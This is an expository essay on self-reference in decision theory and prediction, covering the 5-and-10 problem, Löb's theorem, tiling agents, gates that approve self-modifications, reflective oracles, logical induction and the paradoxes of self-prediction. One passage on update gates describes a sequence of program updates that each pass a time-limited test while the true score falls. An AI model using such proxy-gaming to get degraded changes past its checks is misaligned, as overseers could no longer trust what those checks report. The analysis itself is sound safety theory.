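The agent and its surroundings are two programs that can refer to each other's code. The surroundings program pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "If I take five, I get x, and if I take ten, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes five. Otherwise it takes ten.

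This looks sensible, and one would expect the agent to take ten. But let P be the sentence "If the agent takes five, it gets five, and if it takes ten, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent can find.
2. The agent then takes five, since five is more than nothing.
3. It gets five, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take ten. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so the second half of P is true too.
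5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can work through these steps, so it can prove □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove P, and so it takes five.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* sets out a similar derivation in symbols and questions whether it is valid. The derivation is not circular, even though step 1 supposes that there is a proof and step 6 concludes that there is one. Step 5 establishes only a conditional, and Löb's theorem lets the agent derive P from it.

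P is true, and the agent makes no logical error in proving it. The second half of P is true because the agent never takes ten. The agent goes wrong by treating it as information about what it would get if it took ten. Further thought does not correct this mistake. An agent that stopped searching for a proof early would not find one and would take ten, whereas one that searches for long enough always takes five.

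Demski and Garrabrant admit that they have "slightly cheated" by making ten the default and five the response to a proof. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof about what both actions lead to and then takes the better action. Its choice depends on the order in which it searches proofs. In this example, the correct sentence, that five pays five and ten pays ten, follows immediately from the second program's code. An agent that tried short proofs first would therefore probably prove it before P, but in a more complicated situation the misleading proof could be shorter.

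The problem also arises for agents that don't use proofs. An agent may compare the results it expects from each action, given that it takes that action. If it is certain that it will take five, it assigns a probability of 0 to taking ten. Calculating the expected result of taking ten then requires dividing 0 by 0.

One remedy is to have the agent take any action it proves it will not take. A proof of P then no longer guarantees that the agent takes five, so step 2 fails. But *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that such an agent faces a different difficulty, the troll bridge problem.

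Suppose a troll will blow up a bridge if and only if an agent crosses it and the agent's proof system is inconsistent. The agent's system is consistent, so it could cross safely. But the agent reasons that if it could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross despite that proof only if its system were inconsistent, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. It concludes that if it can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it doesn't cross.

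### Approving a successor

Self-trust also matters when an agent builds another agent or rewrites its own code. Suppose agent M₁ acts only when it can prove that an action serves its goal, and it is considering building M₂, which follows the same rule. A successor is usually worth building because it will meet situations its builder did not foresee or find solutions its builder missed. M₁ therefore has to approve M₂ without knowing exactly what it will do, so it cannot check each action separately.

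M₁ can prove that M₂ will perform only actions that M₂ has proved serve the goal. To conclude that those actions do serve the goal, M₁ also needs the premise that whatever M₂ proves is true. If both agents use the same consistent proof system, Löb's theorem implies that M₁ cannot prove this premise. M₁ could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the last.

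Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the draft, defines "tiling" agents as those that approve the construction of highly similar agents, creating a repeating pattern.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that M₁ has to affirm every judgement its successor, M₂, might make, which is harder than accepting one particular judgement. One solution it considers is to let M₂ think but not act, for example by restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, but this limits M₂'s independence. Another is to replace truth with a notion of assertibility that a system can apply to its own reasoning, which gives M₁ a weaker assurance than a proof that M₂'s conclusions are true.

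*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether proof is worth insisting on. An agent that proves something about its surroundings has to assume prior probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its memory, so its proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is a good reason to look for a form of trust that does not require proof, though it does not remove the Löbian obstacle.

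### A general procedure for approving updates

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies how to approve changes to an agent's program without requiring the agent to prove anything about itself. An automated procedure, which the paper calls a gate, decides whether to replace the current program p with a proposed program q. The gate could be a set of tests, a reward model (a program trained to score outputs) or an automated reviewer. It must always reach a decision. Ideally it would be sound (approving only improvements) and complete (approving every improvement).

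No gate, meaning a program that approves or rejects proposed replacements for other programs, can approve every improvement and reject everything else. The proof gives a program a score of 1 if it prints 1 and stops when given the input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that scores 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, some program q can run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, then print 0 if the gate approves or 1 if it rejects, and stop. So the gate either approves a program that is no better than p or rejects an improvement.

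Moser and colleagues show that no gate can meet even a weaker requirement, which is to find some improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one. They construct a list whose first entry is a program like q and whose other entries are all p. If the gate picks the first entry, that program scores 0. If it picks p or nothing, the first entry scores 1 and the gate has missed it.

Randomness does not help a gate that must judge every proposal correctly with probability at least two-thirds, for the same reason that tossing coins does not help a predictor against its contrary program. Hiding the gate's code may prevent an adversary from writing q, but q still exists, so the gate lacks the general guarantee.

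Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are classical and that the first result is close to Rice's theorem. That result also applies to a gate outside the agent, so it is not a special limit on self-approval. It rules out only having both guarantees at once. A gate that approves nothing is sound, and a more useful sound gate approves only updates that come with a proof of improvement in a reliable proof system, as in the Gödel machine that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. Such a gate misses infinitely many improvements, but missing some is acceptable in many applications. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) also claims that improvement is undecidable in general, and that its own design for self-improving programs is equivalent to the Gödel machine.

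Both guarantees become possible if the score depends only on what a program does within a fixed number of steps and the gate checks only a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then run every candidate up to the step limit. The contrary program no longer defeats the gate, because running the gate takes more steps than a candidate is allowed.

The guarantees then apply only to the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises while the true score falls. Suppose a program answers ten questions correctly but always exceeds the time limit. Its time-limited score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes one correct answer fast enough to count and another answer wrong. After five updates, the program has five fast correct answers and five wrong ones, so both scores are 5. Every update passes the gate. An occasional test with a longer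 time limit would reveal the loss.

The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not purely a computer program. They therefore leave open whether human reviewers would do better.

### Trust based on probabilities

An agent that does not demand proof can trust a successor without contradicting Löb's theorem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected value. It knows that it will use the same rule on other occasions, but not which actions the rule will select. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

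The assumptions are strong. Each modification can change only one of the agent's responses, and the agent must have no trouble coordinating its choices on different occasions. It must also expect its choice on another occasion to be at least as valuable as the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Their proof also requires the agent to be able to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which can lead to paradox.

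Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to avoid the paradox. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. A language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a function P that gives the probability of each of its sentences. If the probability of φ lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the system is certain that it does:

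if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

Let G be the sentence "The probability of G is below one-half". If P(G) were 0.3, the system would be certain that P(G) was below one-half, and so certain of G, which would require P(G) to be 1. If P(G) were 0.7, the system would be certain that G was false, which would require P(G) to be 0. The only consistent value is exactly one-half. The system is then certain that P(G) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or in any narrower range around one-half, but it is not certain whether P(G) is below one-half.

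The system loses little self-knowledge, since it knows its own probabilities to any desired precision short of exactness. The practical limitation is much greater because, according to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the proof shows that such probabilities exist but not how to compute them. Demski and colleagues also consider the system computationally infeasible.

### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles use a similar idea for programs that toss coins. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can always answer. A reflective oracle answers questions like "Does this program print 1 with probability above q?", even about programs that consult the oracle itself. For programs that always finish, it must answer yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below q. If the probability is exactly q, it may answer at random.

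Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program will print 1 with probability above one-half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong because the program would never print 1, and one that always answered no would be wrong because the program would always print 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one-half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

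Agents with access to a reflective oracle can reason about one another, and about themselves, without needing an endless series of ever more powerful reasoners. But no ordinary program can fully implement one. Consistency also does not guarantee a good outcome. If a program does whatever the oracle predicts, then both yes and no are correct answers, and one of them may be much worse for the program's user.

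### Logical induction

In 2016, Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced logical induction, a method that a computer can in principle use to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences. As Levine explains, it treats each sentence as a stock whose price on a given day is its probability. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems. The prices must prevent any trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks only a limited amount from making unlimited profits. The method can therefore give a sentence a sensible probability long before anyone proves or refutes it.

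Some of these sentences are about the prices themselves. If today's price for a sentence were repeatedly lower than the expected price next month, a trader could keep buying early and selling later. The prices must eventually rule out such trades, so the system's beliefs about its own future beliefs become accurate in the limit. The method also works for sentences like G. If each sentence in a series states that its own price on a certain day will be below one-half, the prices on those days approach one-half.

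These guarantees hold only in the limit, so they do not specify how long a user has to wait, and the system's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary. Demski and colleagues add that logical induction does not yet support the theory of choice they want to use, and that a result about trust for agents of this kind is still a conjecture.

Accurate self-prediction does not solve the five-and-ten problem either. An agent that uses logical induction could expect to take five and also expect to get nothing if it took ten. It would then take five, which would confirm its first belief, and it would never see evidence against the second. Its designer could make it occasionally choose at random. The agent would then learn what ten pays, but it would still sometimes take the worse option after learning which was better.

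## Can a prediction be true once its subject has heard it?

An agent that takes five dollars because it expects to take five makes its own forecast true. But if a radio station warns of a traffic jam on the coast road at five o'clock, the forecast may turn out false because enough drivers hear it and take another road.

The paradox of predictability concerns a contrary agent in a deterministic world. The facts and the laws of nature together fix what the agent will do, so a predictor who knew all of them should be able to announce it. But whatever the predictor announces, the agent does something else.

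### Scriven's contrary chooser

The contrary device in the earlier example has to read the prediction on a slip of paper, but Scriven argues in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that a person can defy a prediction nobody has told her. An insurer who refuses to cover a driver reveals that he expects her to have an accident, and she may then drive more carefully and avoid one. She could also work out the prediction herself if she had the same information as the predictor.

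She must care more about surprising the predictor than about which option she gets. Suppose an evening at home is worth 5 to her, an evening out is worth 3, and she gets a bonus of 3 for doing what he did not predict. If he predicts that she will stay at home, going out is worth 6, so she goes out. If the bonus were only 1, she would stay at home and his prediction would be true.

Scriven's proof has four steps:

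1. Suppose the predictor's information implies that she will choose a certain option, and he predicts that option.
2. She has the same information and enough time to work out what it implies, so she knows what he has predicted.
3. She therefore chooses something else.
4. The information has implied something false. So if the information is accurate, it implies no prediction of her choice.

Rummens and Cuypers reject the last step. They argue that complete and accurate information would still imply what she does, and that an observer outside the universe could use it to predict her action. The proof shows only that a predictor whose reasoning she can copy will not predict it correctly.

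If a person defies the predictions she hears, someone who knows this and knows what she was told can predict that she will do something else, but this is not very informative if she has many options. With three options, she can prove two predictors wrong at once, but if three predictors each name a different option, one of them must be right.

### Who finishes the calculation?

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that the proof tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. Each has to work out what the other will calculate, so the time each needs depends on how much calculating the other does.

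Suppose the predictor and the chooser each need to calculate for an hour longer than the other does. If the chooser calculates for five hours, the predictor needs six, but if the predictor calculates for six, the chooser needs seven, so no pair of times is long enough for both. If only the predictor finishes, the chooser never learns the prediction and it comes true. If only the chooser finishes, the predictor has to guess.

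Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there is some chooser it cannot predict. Scriven wanted the stronger conclusion that there is some chooser whom no predictor can predict, but this does not follow. He could give the chooser unlimited time, but then the predictor could have unlimited time too. Each might keep calculating forever while waiting for the other, in which case the chooser would never choose.

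This is a good reply to Scriven, but it does not help a predictor that has to announce its prediction to a contrary device. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that the order of causes is what matters here. More computing power does not help a predictor whose answer always reaches the device before the device acts.

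### Goldman's book of life

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1968 that a person could read a complete and true account of his own future. In his story, he finds an old book in a library that describes his whole life. He decides to prove it wrong and turns to an entry for eighteen minutes later, which describes him reading that same sentence. He closes the book so that he won't be reading it then. He later returns to a passage about his childhood, loses track of the time and misremembers when the entry was for. When he looks it up to confirm that the prediction was wrong, he reads the sentence at the predicted minute.

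The story is consistent, so determinism does not rule out such a book. But Goldman's plan fails because he forgets, and a reader who set an alarm as a reminder would have succeeded. The book could not contain a true entry that its reader was sure to read and then defy.

A true book is also much harder to write than a single true prediction. Suppose that 99 out of 100 decisions allow some entry that stays true after the reader has seen it. If the book covers a thousand independent decisions, the chance that all of them allow a true entry is about 1 in 23,000. Rummens and Cuypers call the book a "quirky exception" for this kind of reason.

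### MacKay's argument

The British brain scientist Donald MacKay used predictions to argue that people could choose freely even if their brains were as mechanical as clockwork. He assumed that any change in a person's beliefs also changes her brain. Suppose a scientist forecasts everything Anna's brain will do until she makes a choice. He has to calculate the forecast either for a brain that believes it or for one that does not.

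| | If Anna believes the forecast | If she does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for a brain that does not believe it | false | true |
| Forecast for a brain that believes it | true | false |

Anna would be wrong to believe the first forecast, because believing it would change the brain it describes. She would be right to believe the second, but also right to reject it. So there is no detailed forecast that she would be both right to believe and wrong to reject. MacKay concluded that her choice is "logically indeterminate" for her until she makes it.

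One objection is that this conclusion commits a modal fallacy by confusing what is the case with what would be the case in other circumstances. If the scientist locks the first forecast in a drawer and Anna never hears of it, the forecast is true. It would have been false if she had believed it, but she does not, so nothing about her choice is left open. Similarly, a note reading "This envelope is sealed" is true while it is inside the sealed envelope, even though opening the envelope to read it makes it false.

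Rummens and Cuypers make a related objection, which they credit to D. A. Evans and P. T. Landsberg. They think MacKay assumes what he needs to prove, because he in effect counts a forecast as true only if it would remain true however its subject reacted.

Making each forecast depend explicitly on what Anna believes repairs the argument. Takács does this in the example of Peter, whose brain changes when he reads a prediction of his own decision. Takács draws on an amendment to MacKay that J. W. N. Watkins published in 1971. The predictions for Peter's original and changed states do not conflict, because they start from different facts. The repaired argument shows that no complete forecast of a person's brain is accurate both if that person believes it and if they do not. But Anna either believes the forecast or does not, so her choice may still be determined.

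The argument also depends on how detailed the forecasts are. Both of the scientist's forecasts may include Anna taking the train. If so, she would be right to believe the forecast "Anna will take the train" and wrong to disbelieve it.

### When announced forecasts come true

Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed in 1954 that forecasts can often remain true after publication, even when people react to them. Suppose a club announces what share of its members will attend a party. Three in ten members will come whatever the forecast is, and two in ten will stay away. The other five in ten dislike crowds, some more than others. Each comes only if the forecast is below a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the club announces a share p, the share who come is

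0.3 + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.5p.

If the club forecasts a turnout of 0.8, 0.4 of the members come, and if it forecasts 0.4, 0.6 come. A forecast p is true only if p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so p is 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533. If the club announces this figure, 0.533 of the members come. The forecast is true even though many of them have reacted to it, because the club has taken their reactions into account.

Suppose every member comes if the announced attendance forecast is below one-half and stays away otherwise. Then no announced forecast can be true. The fraction attending can only be 0 or 1, but everyone comes if the forecast is 0, and nobody comes if it is 1.

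The two clubs differ in continuity. In the first, a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in attendance, whereas in the second, attendance jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches one-half. If there are no jumps, some forecast must be true. Attendance cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal at some point as the forecast rises from 0 to 1. Simon, and later Grunberg and Modigliani, used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

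A crowd can be easier to predict than its members. Each crowd-hater in the first club stays home once the forecast passes her limit, but the limits differ, so total attendance changes smoothly with the forecast. The second club is hard to predict because everyone has the same limit and so changes their decision at the same forecast.

Attendance at a real club must be a whole number. With 100 members, the formula gives an attendance of 53.5 for a forecast of 53, and 53 for a forecast of 54. If we round 53.5 up to 54, no forecast is exactly right, but a forecast of 53 is wrong by only one person.

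The theorem guarantees that a true forecast exists, but the club still has to find it. If it wrongly believes that attendance will be 0.8 − 0.3p, it announces 0.615 and only 0.492 of the members come. Trial and error may also fail. If attendance is 1 − p, the true forecast is one-half, but a club that first announces 0.8 and then always announces the previous attendance will alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

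There may also be several true forecasts. Suppose members come only if they expect a crowd, so everyone comes if the forecast turnout is above one-half and nobody comes otherwise. Forecasts of 0 and 1 would each come true, so the club decides whether there will be a party by choosing which one to announce.

### Announcing a probability

A predictor facing a contrary agent might announce a probability instead of a definite outcome. If it announces a probability p that a device will display 1, and the device does so with probability 1 − p, the forecast is correct when p is one-half. But a device can instead display 1 whenever the announced probability is below one-half, and 0 otherwise. The real probability of a 1 is then either 0 or 1, and never matches the announced probability. Announcing probabilities helps only if the agent's response changes gradually with the probability announced.

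Scriven claims that a contrary chooser can defeat statistical forecasts as easily as definite ones. If the predictor forecasts that she will choose from the first half of a list r per cent of the time, she can choose from it 100 − r per cent of the time. This rule defeats every forecast except 50 per cent, which it makes true. She could defeat that one by choosing from the first half 70 per cent of the time, but the frequency of her choices would then jump when the forecast reached 50 per cent. Any rule that defeats every such forecast must have a jump somewhere.

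### What the paradox shows about determinism

Takács argues that the paradox refutes scientific determinism, which she treats as equivalent to the claim that every event is predictable in principle. Her proof supposes that a predictor inside the universe predicts every event correctly, then adds a device that defeats it by lighting whichever of two bulbs it did not choose. This is a good argument against such a predictor, but it refutes determinism only if determinism includes predictability, and under the usual definition it does not. The device itself is reliable because the same choice always has the same effect, as one would expect if determinism were true.

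Scriven takes determinism to mean that people could explain the choice afterwards, and he concludes, more carefully, that determinism is false only in the sense of predictability.

Rummens (2022) explains in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that an embedded predictor that fails with a contrary device may still have a correct prediction stored in its memory, but be unable to reveal it without making it false. Rummens also doubts that the idea of an external predictor is clear enough to keep, because nobody has specified what powers a predictor outside the universe would have.

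Ismael gives a separate reason why determinism does not imply that anyone inside the universe could predict everything. Because no signal travels faster than light, a predictor at noon cannot know what is happening at that moment half a light-hour away. But a signal from there could reach the device by half past twelve and change what it does at one o'clock. Even in Newton's physics, which has no such speed limit, a predictor could collect any number of facts without learning that it had all the ones that mattered.

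This is convincing about predicting everything, but it does not explain why the predictor fails with the contrary device. Even if the device were in a sealed room where no distant event affected it, the written prediction would still be wrong. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, makes a similar point about appeals to imprecise measurements. A device might turn on its green light whenever a lever is within a certain range, so a predictor could tolerate small errors about the lever's position. Ismael accepts that a full explanation must also mention that the prediction interferes with its target.

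Dorst looks for a deeper explanation in the nature of laws. He defends Humeanism, the view that the laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens, including the future. On this view the laws depend partly on what the device will do, so he argues that a predictor cannot know them in advance. The paradox does not seem to require this limit on knowledge, because a predictor who knows the laws, the device and its own next move can know what the device will display and still be unable to announce it.

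Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, gives the simplest diagnosis, that nobody can make a prediction and defeat it with the same act. He imagines a row of falling dominoes and a heavy block that fits into either of two slots, one where it holds up the last domino and one where it lets the domino fall. The predictor must put the block in the first slot to predict a fall and in the second to predict that the domino will stand. Described without the word "predict", the task is to hold up a domino that falls or let fall a domino that stands. Obviously nobody can do either, because the dominoes behave exactly as physical laws require.

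If the predictor swaps the labels on the slots, every prediction comes true. Syrakos infers that the paradox depends on the meanings people give to physical events. This is right about the dominoes, but relabelling does not solve the problem in general. Once a predictor has settled on a code, someone can build a device that reverses predictions in that code, and a person who understands the new labels can also defy the predictions.

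The paradox is compatible with determinism. An event may be determined even if its subject's response would make any announced prediction of it false. Nor does the paradox show that people have free will, since a device made of two bulbs and a switch can also make a prediction false. Rummens and Cuypers think it reveals a modest kind of control, in that people can accept or reject a prediction depending on what else they know. Someone who would have ignored a forecast of her vote may defy it after learning that the forecaster wanted to manipulate her. A deterministic brain could have this useful ability.

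### A system that is its own audience

An outside forecaster can keep a prediction secret from its subject. A system that predicts its own conduct can do this only if the part that controls its conduct does not use the prediction, as when a computer stores a forecast in a file that its control program never opens. Otherwise the forecast can influence what the system does, and it is correct only if it still matches the system's conduct after that influence.

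Suppose a woman works more slowly when she expects a job to take longer. If she expects it to take d days, it takes her 3 + d/2 days. A forecast of four days leads to five, and a forecast of ten leads to eight. Only a forecast of six is correct. She can find it by solving d = 3 + d/2, or by starting with four and repeatedly using the result as her next forecast, which gives 5, 5.5, 5.75 and so on towards six.

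If a system always does the opposite of what it is told it will do, no prediction about that behavior stays true once the system has heard it. Syrakos describes a computer that simulates the whole room around it, including its own mechanical arm, which will place the block in the domino game. The simulation gets stuck when the arm moves, because the movement depends on a forecast the computer has not finished. Whether it assumes that the domino will fall or stand, it calculates the opposite. An observer who knows what the computer does when it finds no consistent answer could still privately predict where the arm will put the block.

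Syrakos also argues that no working computer can predict its own future state, even one that is not contrary. Suppose that after one minute of calculation it has a complete representation of its state at two minutes. At two minutes, it will have a representation of its state at four minutes, so the first representation already contains the second, and by the same reasoning those for eight minutes, sixteen and so on. A finite memory cannot hold all of them unless the computer's state stops changing or repeats. The argument depends on the forecast covering every bit of memory. A computer that forecasts only whether it will print "finished" by noon can ignore most of those bits.

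Some questions about a system's own conduct have no wrong answers. Ismael imagines asking a machine what answer it is about to display. Whatever it displays is correct, because displaying that answer is the conduct it was asked to predict. Training a system to forecast itself can similarly make its forecasts correct if the training changes its conduct to match them.

An accurate self-forecast is therefore not always evidence of self-knowledge. If the woman says a job will take her six days and it does, she may have understood how she works, or she may have picked a number at random and slowed down to meet it. An experimenter could help separate these explanations by also timing her on similar jobs without a forecast.

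## Can someone predict a choice while still making it?

A woman who forecasts that a job will take six days is predicting how fast she will work, which is only partly up to her. But if a diner choosing between red and white wine tries to predict her order, she is predicting something she is about to decide.

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that a person should not try to predict a choice while making it. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. When a diner is choosing between red and white wine, the waiter may think it 70 per cent likely that she will order white, and she may think the same about her dinner next week. But while she is choosing tonight's wine, she should not assign a probability to either order.

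Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that someone making a choice does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all, not even one-half each.

The weak thesis is plausible, since a diner who is certain she will order white wine seems to have finished choosing. Certainty about one's own choice can also spoil the comparison between options, as in the five-and-ten problem. But even the weak thesis conflicts with the common assumption in game theory that all players know they are all rational. A player who knows he is rational, and can work out which moves are rational, knows he will not make any other move. Rabinowicz replies that, for most purposes, each player only needs to believe that the others are rational.

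### The betting argument

The main argument for the strong thesis assumes that the bets people accept reveal their probabilities. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, describe the usual way to measure these probabilities. A person considers a bet fair at a given price if she is willing either to buy or to sell it at that price. Her degree of belief is the price divided by the prize. If she considers €90 a fair price for a bet that pays €200 if it rains, her probability for rain is 0.45.

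Suppose that white wine is worth €4 more to the diner than red, and that someone offers her a bet on her ordering red. Rabinowicz explains Spohn's argument with two bets like these:

| Price | Prize if she orders red | Price ÷ prize | Net gain | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €15 | 2/3 | €5 | buys the bet and orders red |
| €4 | €6 | 2/3 | €2 | declines the bet and orders white |

If she assigned probability p to ordering red, she should expect to gain 15p − 10 from the first bet and 6p − 4 from the second. Both amounts are positive if p is above 2/3 and negative if it is below, so no value of p explains why she buys one bet and declines the other. Her decision depends only on whether the net gain from winning exceeds €4.

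Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the difficulty to Frank Ramsey's 1926 proposal to measure belief by betting. A bet on rain reveals how likely the bettor thinks rain is, because she cannot make it rain. But if she bets that she will order red wine, the bet simply pays her to order it, so her response reveals what she prefers, not what she expects.

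Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives a different argument. Suppose the diner prefers white, and someone offers her a bet that pays €10 if she orders it. She can pay any price up to €10 without losing money, because she can order white and collect the prize. Her betting rate for white is therefore 1. If this is also her probability, she is certain that she will order white, and by the weak thesis red is no longer an option for her. Principles of rational choice are supposed to rule out inferior options, but here none would be left. Levi thinks this makes the principles pointless, though he does not call it a contradiction. He avoids the problem by giving up the probabilities she would assign to her own options.

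### Objections to the thesis

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects the assumption that probabilities are betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop. The bet changes how likely he is to fall asleep, so it is a bad way to measure what he believed beforehand. Similarly, a warm thermometer gives a poor reading of a thimbleful of cold water because it warms the water, but the water still had a temperature before anyone measured it.

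Rabinowicz adds that the betting argument would also rule out predicting one's future choices, which Levi allows. A bet on going for a run tomorrow gives the bettor a reason to run, so by the same reasoning she could not assign a probability to running. Levi therefore needs a way to limit the argument to present choices. One could imagine that the bettor forgets the bet as soon as she accepts it, so that it does not affect what she does tomorrow. She would have no time to forget a bet on a choice she is making now.

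Rabinowicz also objects that a willingness to do two things together need not include a willingness to do either alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Likewise, a diner who doubts that she will order white should not pay €10 for a bet that can pay at most €10. Levi replies that she controls both the bet and the order, so such doubts do not arise. But Levi accepts that his argument works only if probabilities are betting rates, so his reply does not answer Hájek.

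Someone who is certain she will choose rationally may not know which option is rational, and Hájek points out that she may be deliberating to find out. He imagines a person choosing between jobs at two universities when one raises its offer by $10,000. She naturally thinks she is now more likely to go there, although she has not finished deciding.

Spohn also gives an argument that does not depend on bets. To compare the wines, the diner considers how much she would enjoy each one if she ordered it. How likely she is to order it makes no difference to this comparison, so a theory of choice does not need that probability. Levi agrees that such probabilities are useless in deliberation, though he accepts that people could have them for their own options.

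In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, Joyce (2002) replies that beliefs about one's own acts are essential to agency. Liu and Price explain that he agrees "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy, but thinks such beliefs help explain how a decision comes about. In his model, the diner's confidence that she will decide on white rises as white comes to seem better. She might start at 0.5, reach 0.8 when she chooses fish, and have decided when she reaches 1. Hájek cites similar models by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which deliberation consists largely of revising these probabilities.

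The reasoning that Joyce calls a fallacy is not always fallacious. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes Bob, who, like Scriven's contrary chooser, enjoys defying predictions, including his own. If Bob thinks he is likely to order red wine, this gives him a reason to order white. Most diners don't care how likely they are to order red, so the probability is irrelevant to their choice. They can still have a belief about it, just as a diner can have an opinion about the waiter's age while she chooses her wine.

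### Liu and Price's narrower thesis

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of the thesis that does not depend on betting. Hájek had objected that a person's probabilities would have to vanish when she starts deliberating and reappear when she stops. Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. In their example, the detective Marple is 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler is guilty. At lunch she learns something relevant, and she spends the afternoon working out what it implies. At three o'clock it would be misleading to say that she is still 75 per cent confident, but she has not yet reached a new figure.

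This explains how a gap can occur, but a person who could think about two things at once would not need one. Liu and Price find a stronger reason in what philosophers call transparency, which Richard Moran discussed in detail in 2001. If someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I look out of the window rather than examine my mind, and by settling whether it is raining I also settle what I believe. Moran thinks the same is true of action. To answer "What am I going to do now?", a person normally considers what would be best to do.

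Liu and Price imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He can answer the question about tomorrow by predicting, though he is often wrong. One morning, exasperated, she asks whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it today. On Moran's view, her second question just repeats her first, because the guest can answer it only by deciding.

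But I can imagine the guest giving two separate answers. He might truthfully reply, "I have ordered toast on six of the last seven mornings, so I probably will, but let me think." His prediction uses the same evidence the owner has, and he can make it before he decides. It does not tell her whether he wants toast, which is what she asked. Liu and Price come close to accepting this when they imagine a phone that predicts the guest's order while he deliberates. They do not count the phone as part of the agent, because it takes no responsibility for his decision, but they concede that this depends on how one defines an agent.

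The remaining part of the thesis is that a prediction cannot replace a decision. Even if there is excellent evidence about what the guest usually orders for breakfast, he still has to decide what to order.

### Certainty through deciding

Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart had drawn a similar distinction in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958). They argued that a person can become certain of her future conduct either from evidence or by deciding. If she has always cried at sad films, she can infer that she will cry at the next one. But when she decides to leave at six, she becomes certain of when she will leave without discovering any new fact about herself. If a friend asks why, she mentions the train she wants to catch, which is a reason for leaving and not evidence that she will leave.

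Hampshire and Hart also held that someone who claims, before deciding, to know from evidence what she will do is treating the matter as not up to her. This fits a person who says "I know I'll cry" better than one who says "I know I'll have the soup, I always do". The second has noticed a habit but can still order something else.

*On Knowing One's Own Mind* (Austin, 1972) connects knowing one's own mind with having made up one's mind. It distinguishes questions of fact, which call for an opinion based on evidence, from issues, which call for action. A person who knows her own mind on an issue may still change it, but she must be able to give a good reason.

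A decision alone does not justify certainty. The woman is entitled to be sure that she will leave at six only because she also has evidence that she can walk, that nobody will lock the door and that she usually does what she decides. If she decided to run a marathon tomorrow without having trained, the decision would not make her any more certain to finish. Evidence supports her belief that she can carry out her decision, and the decision determines which of several possible things she will do.

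### Anscombe's shopping list

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known account of this kind of knowledge in *Intention* (1957). She contrasts "I am going to be sick", which is usually a prediction, with "I am going to take a walk", which usually expresses an intention. Both are about the future and turn out true or false, but a speaker normally justifies them in different ways.

To explain the difference, she imagines a man going round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The list and the detective's record may contain exactly the same words. But if both have "butter" on them and the man has bought margarine, the detective's mistake is in his record, which he should correct, while the shopper's mistake is in what he did. It would be absurd for the shopper to change "butter" to "margarine" on his list.

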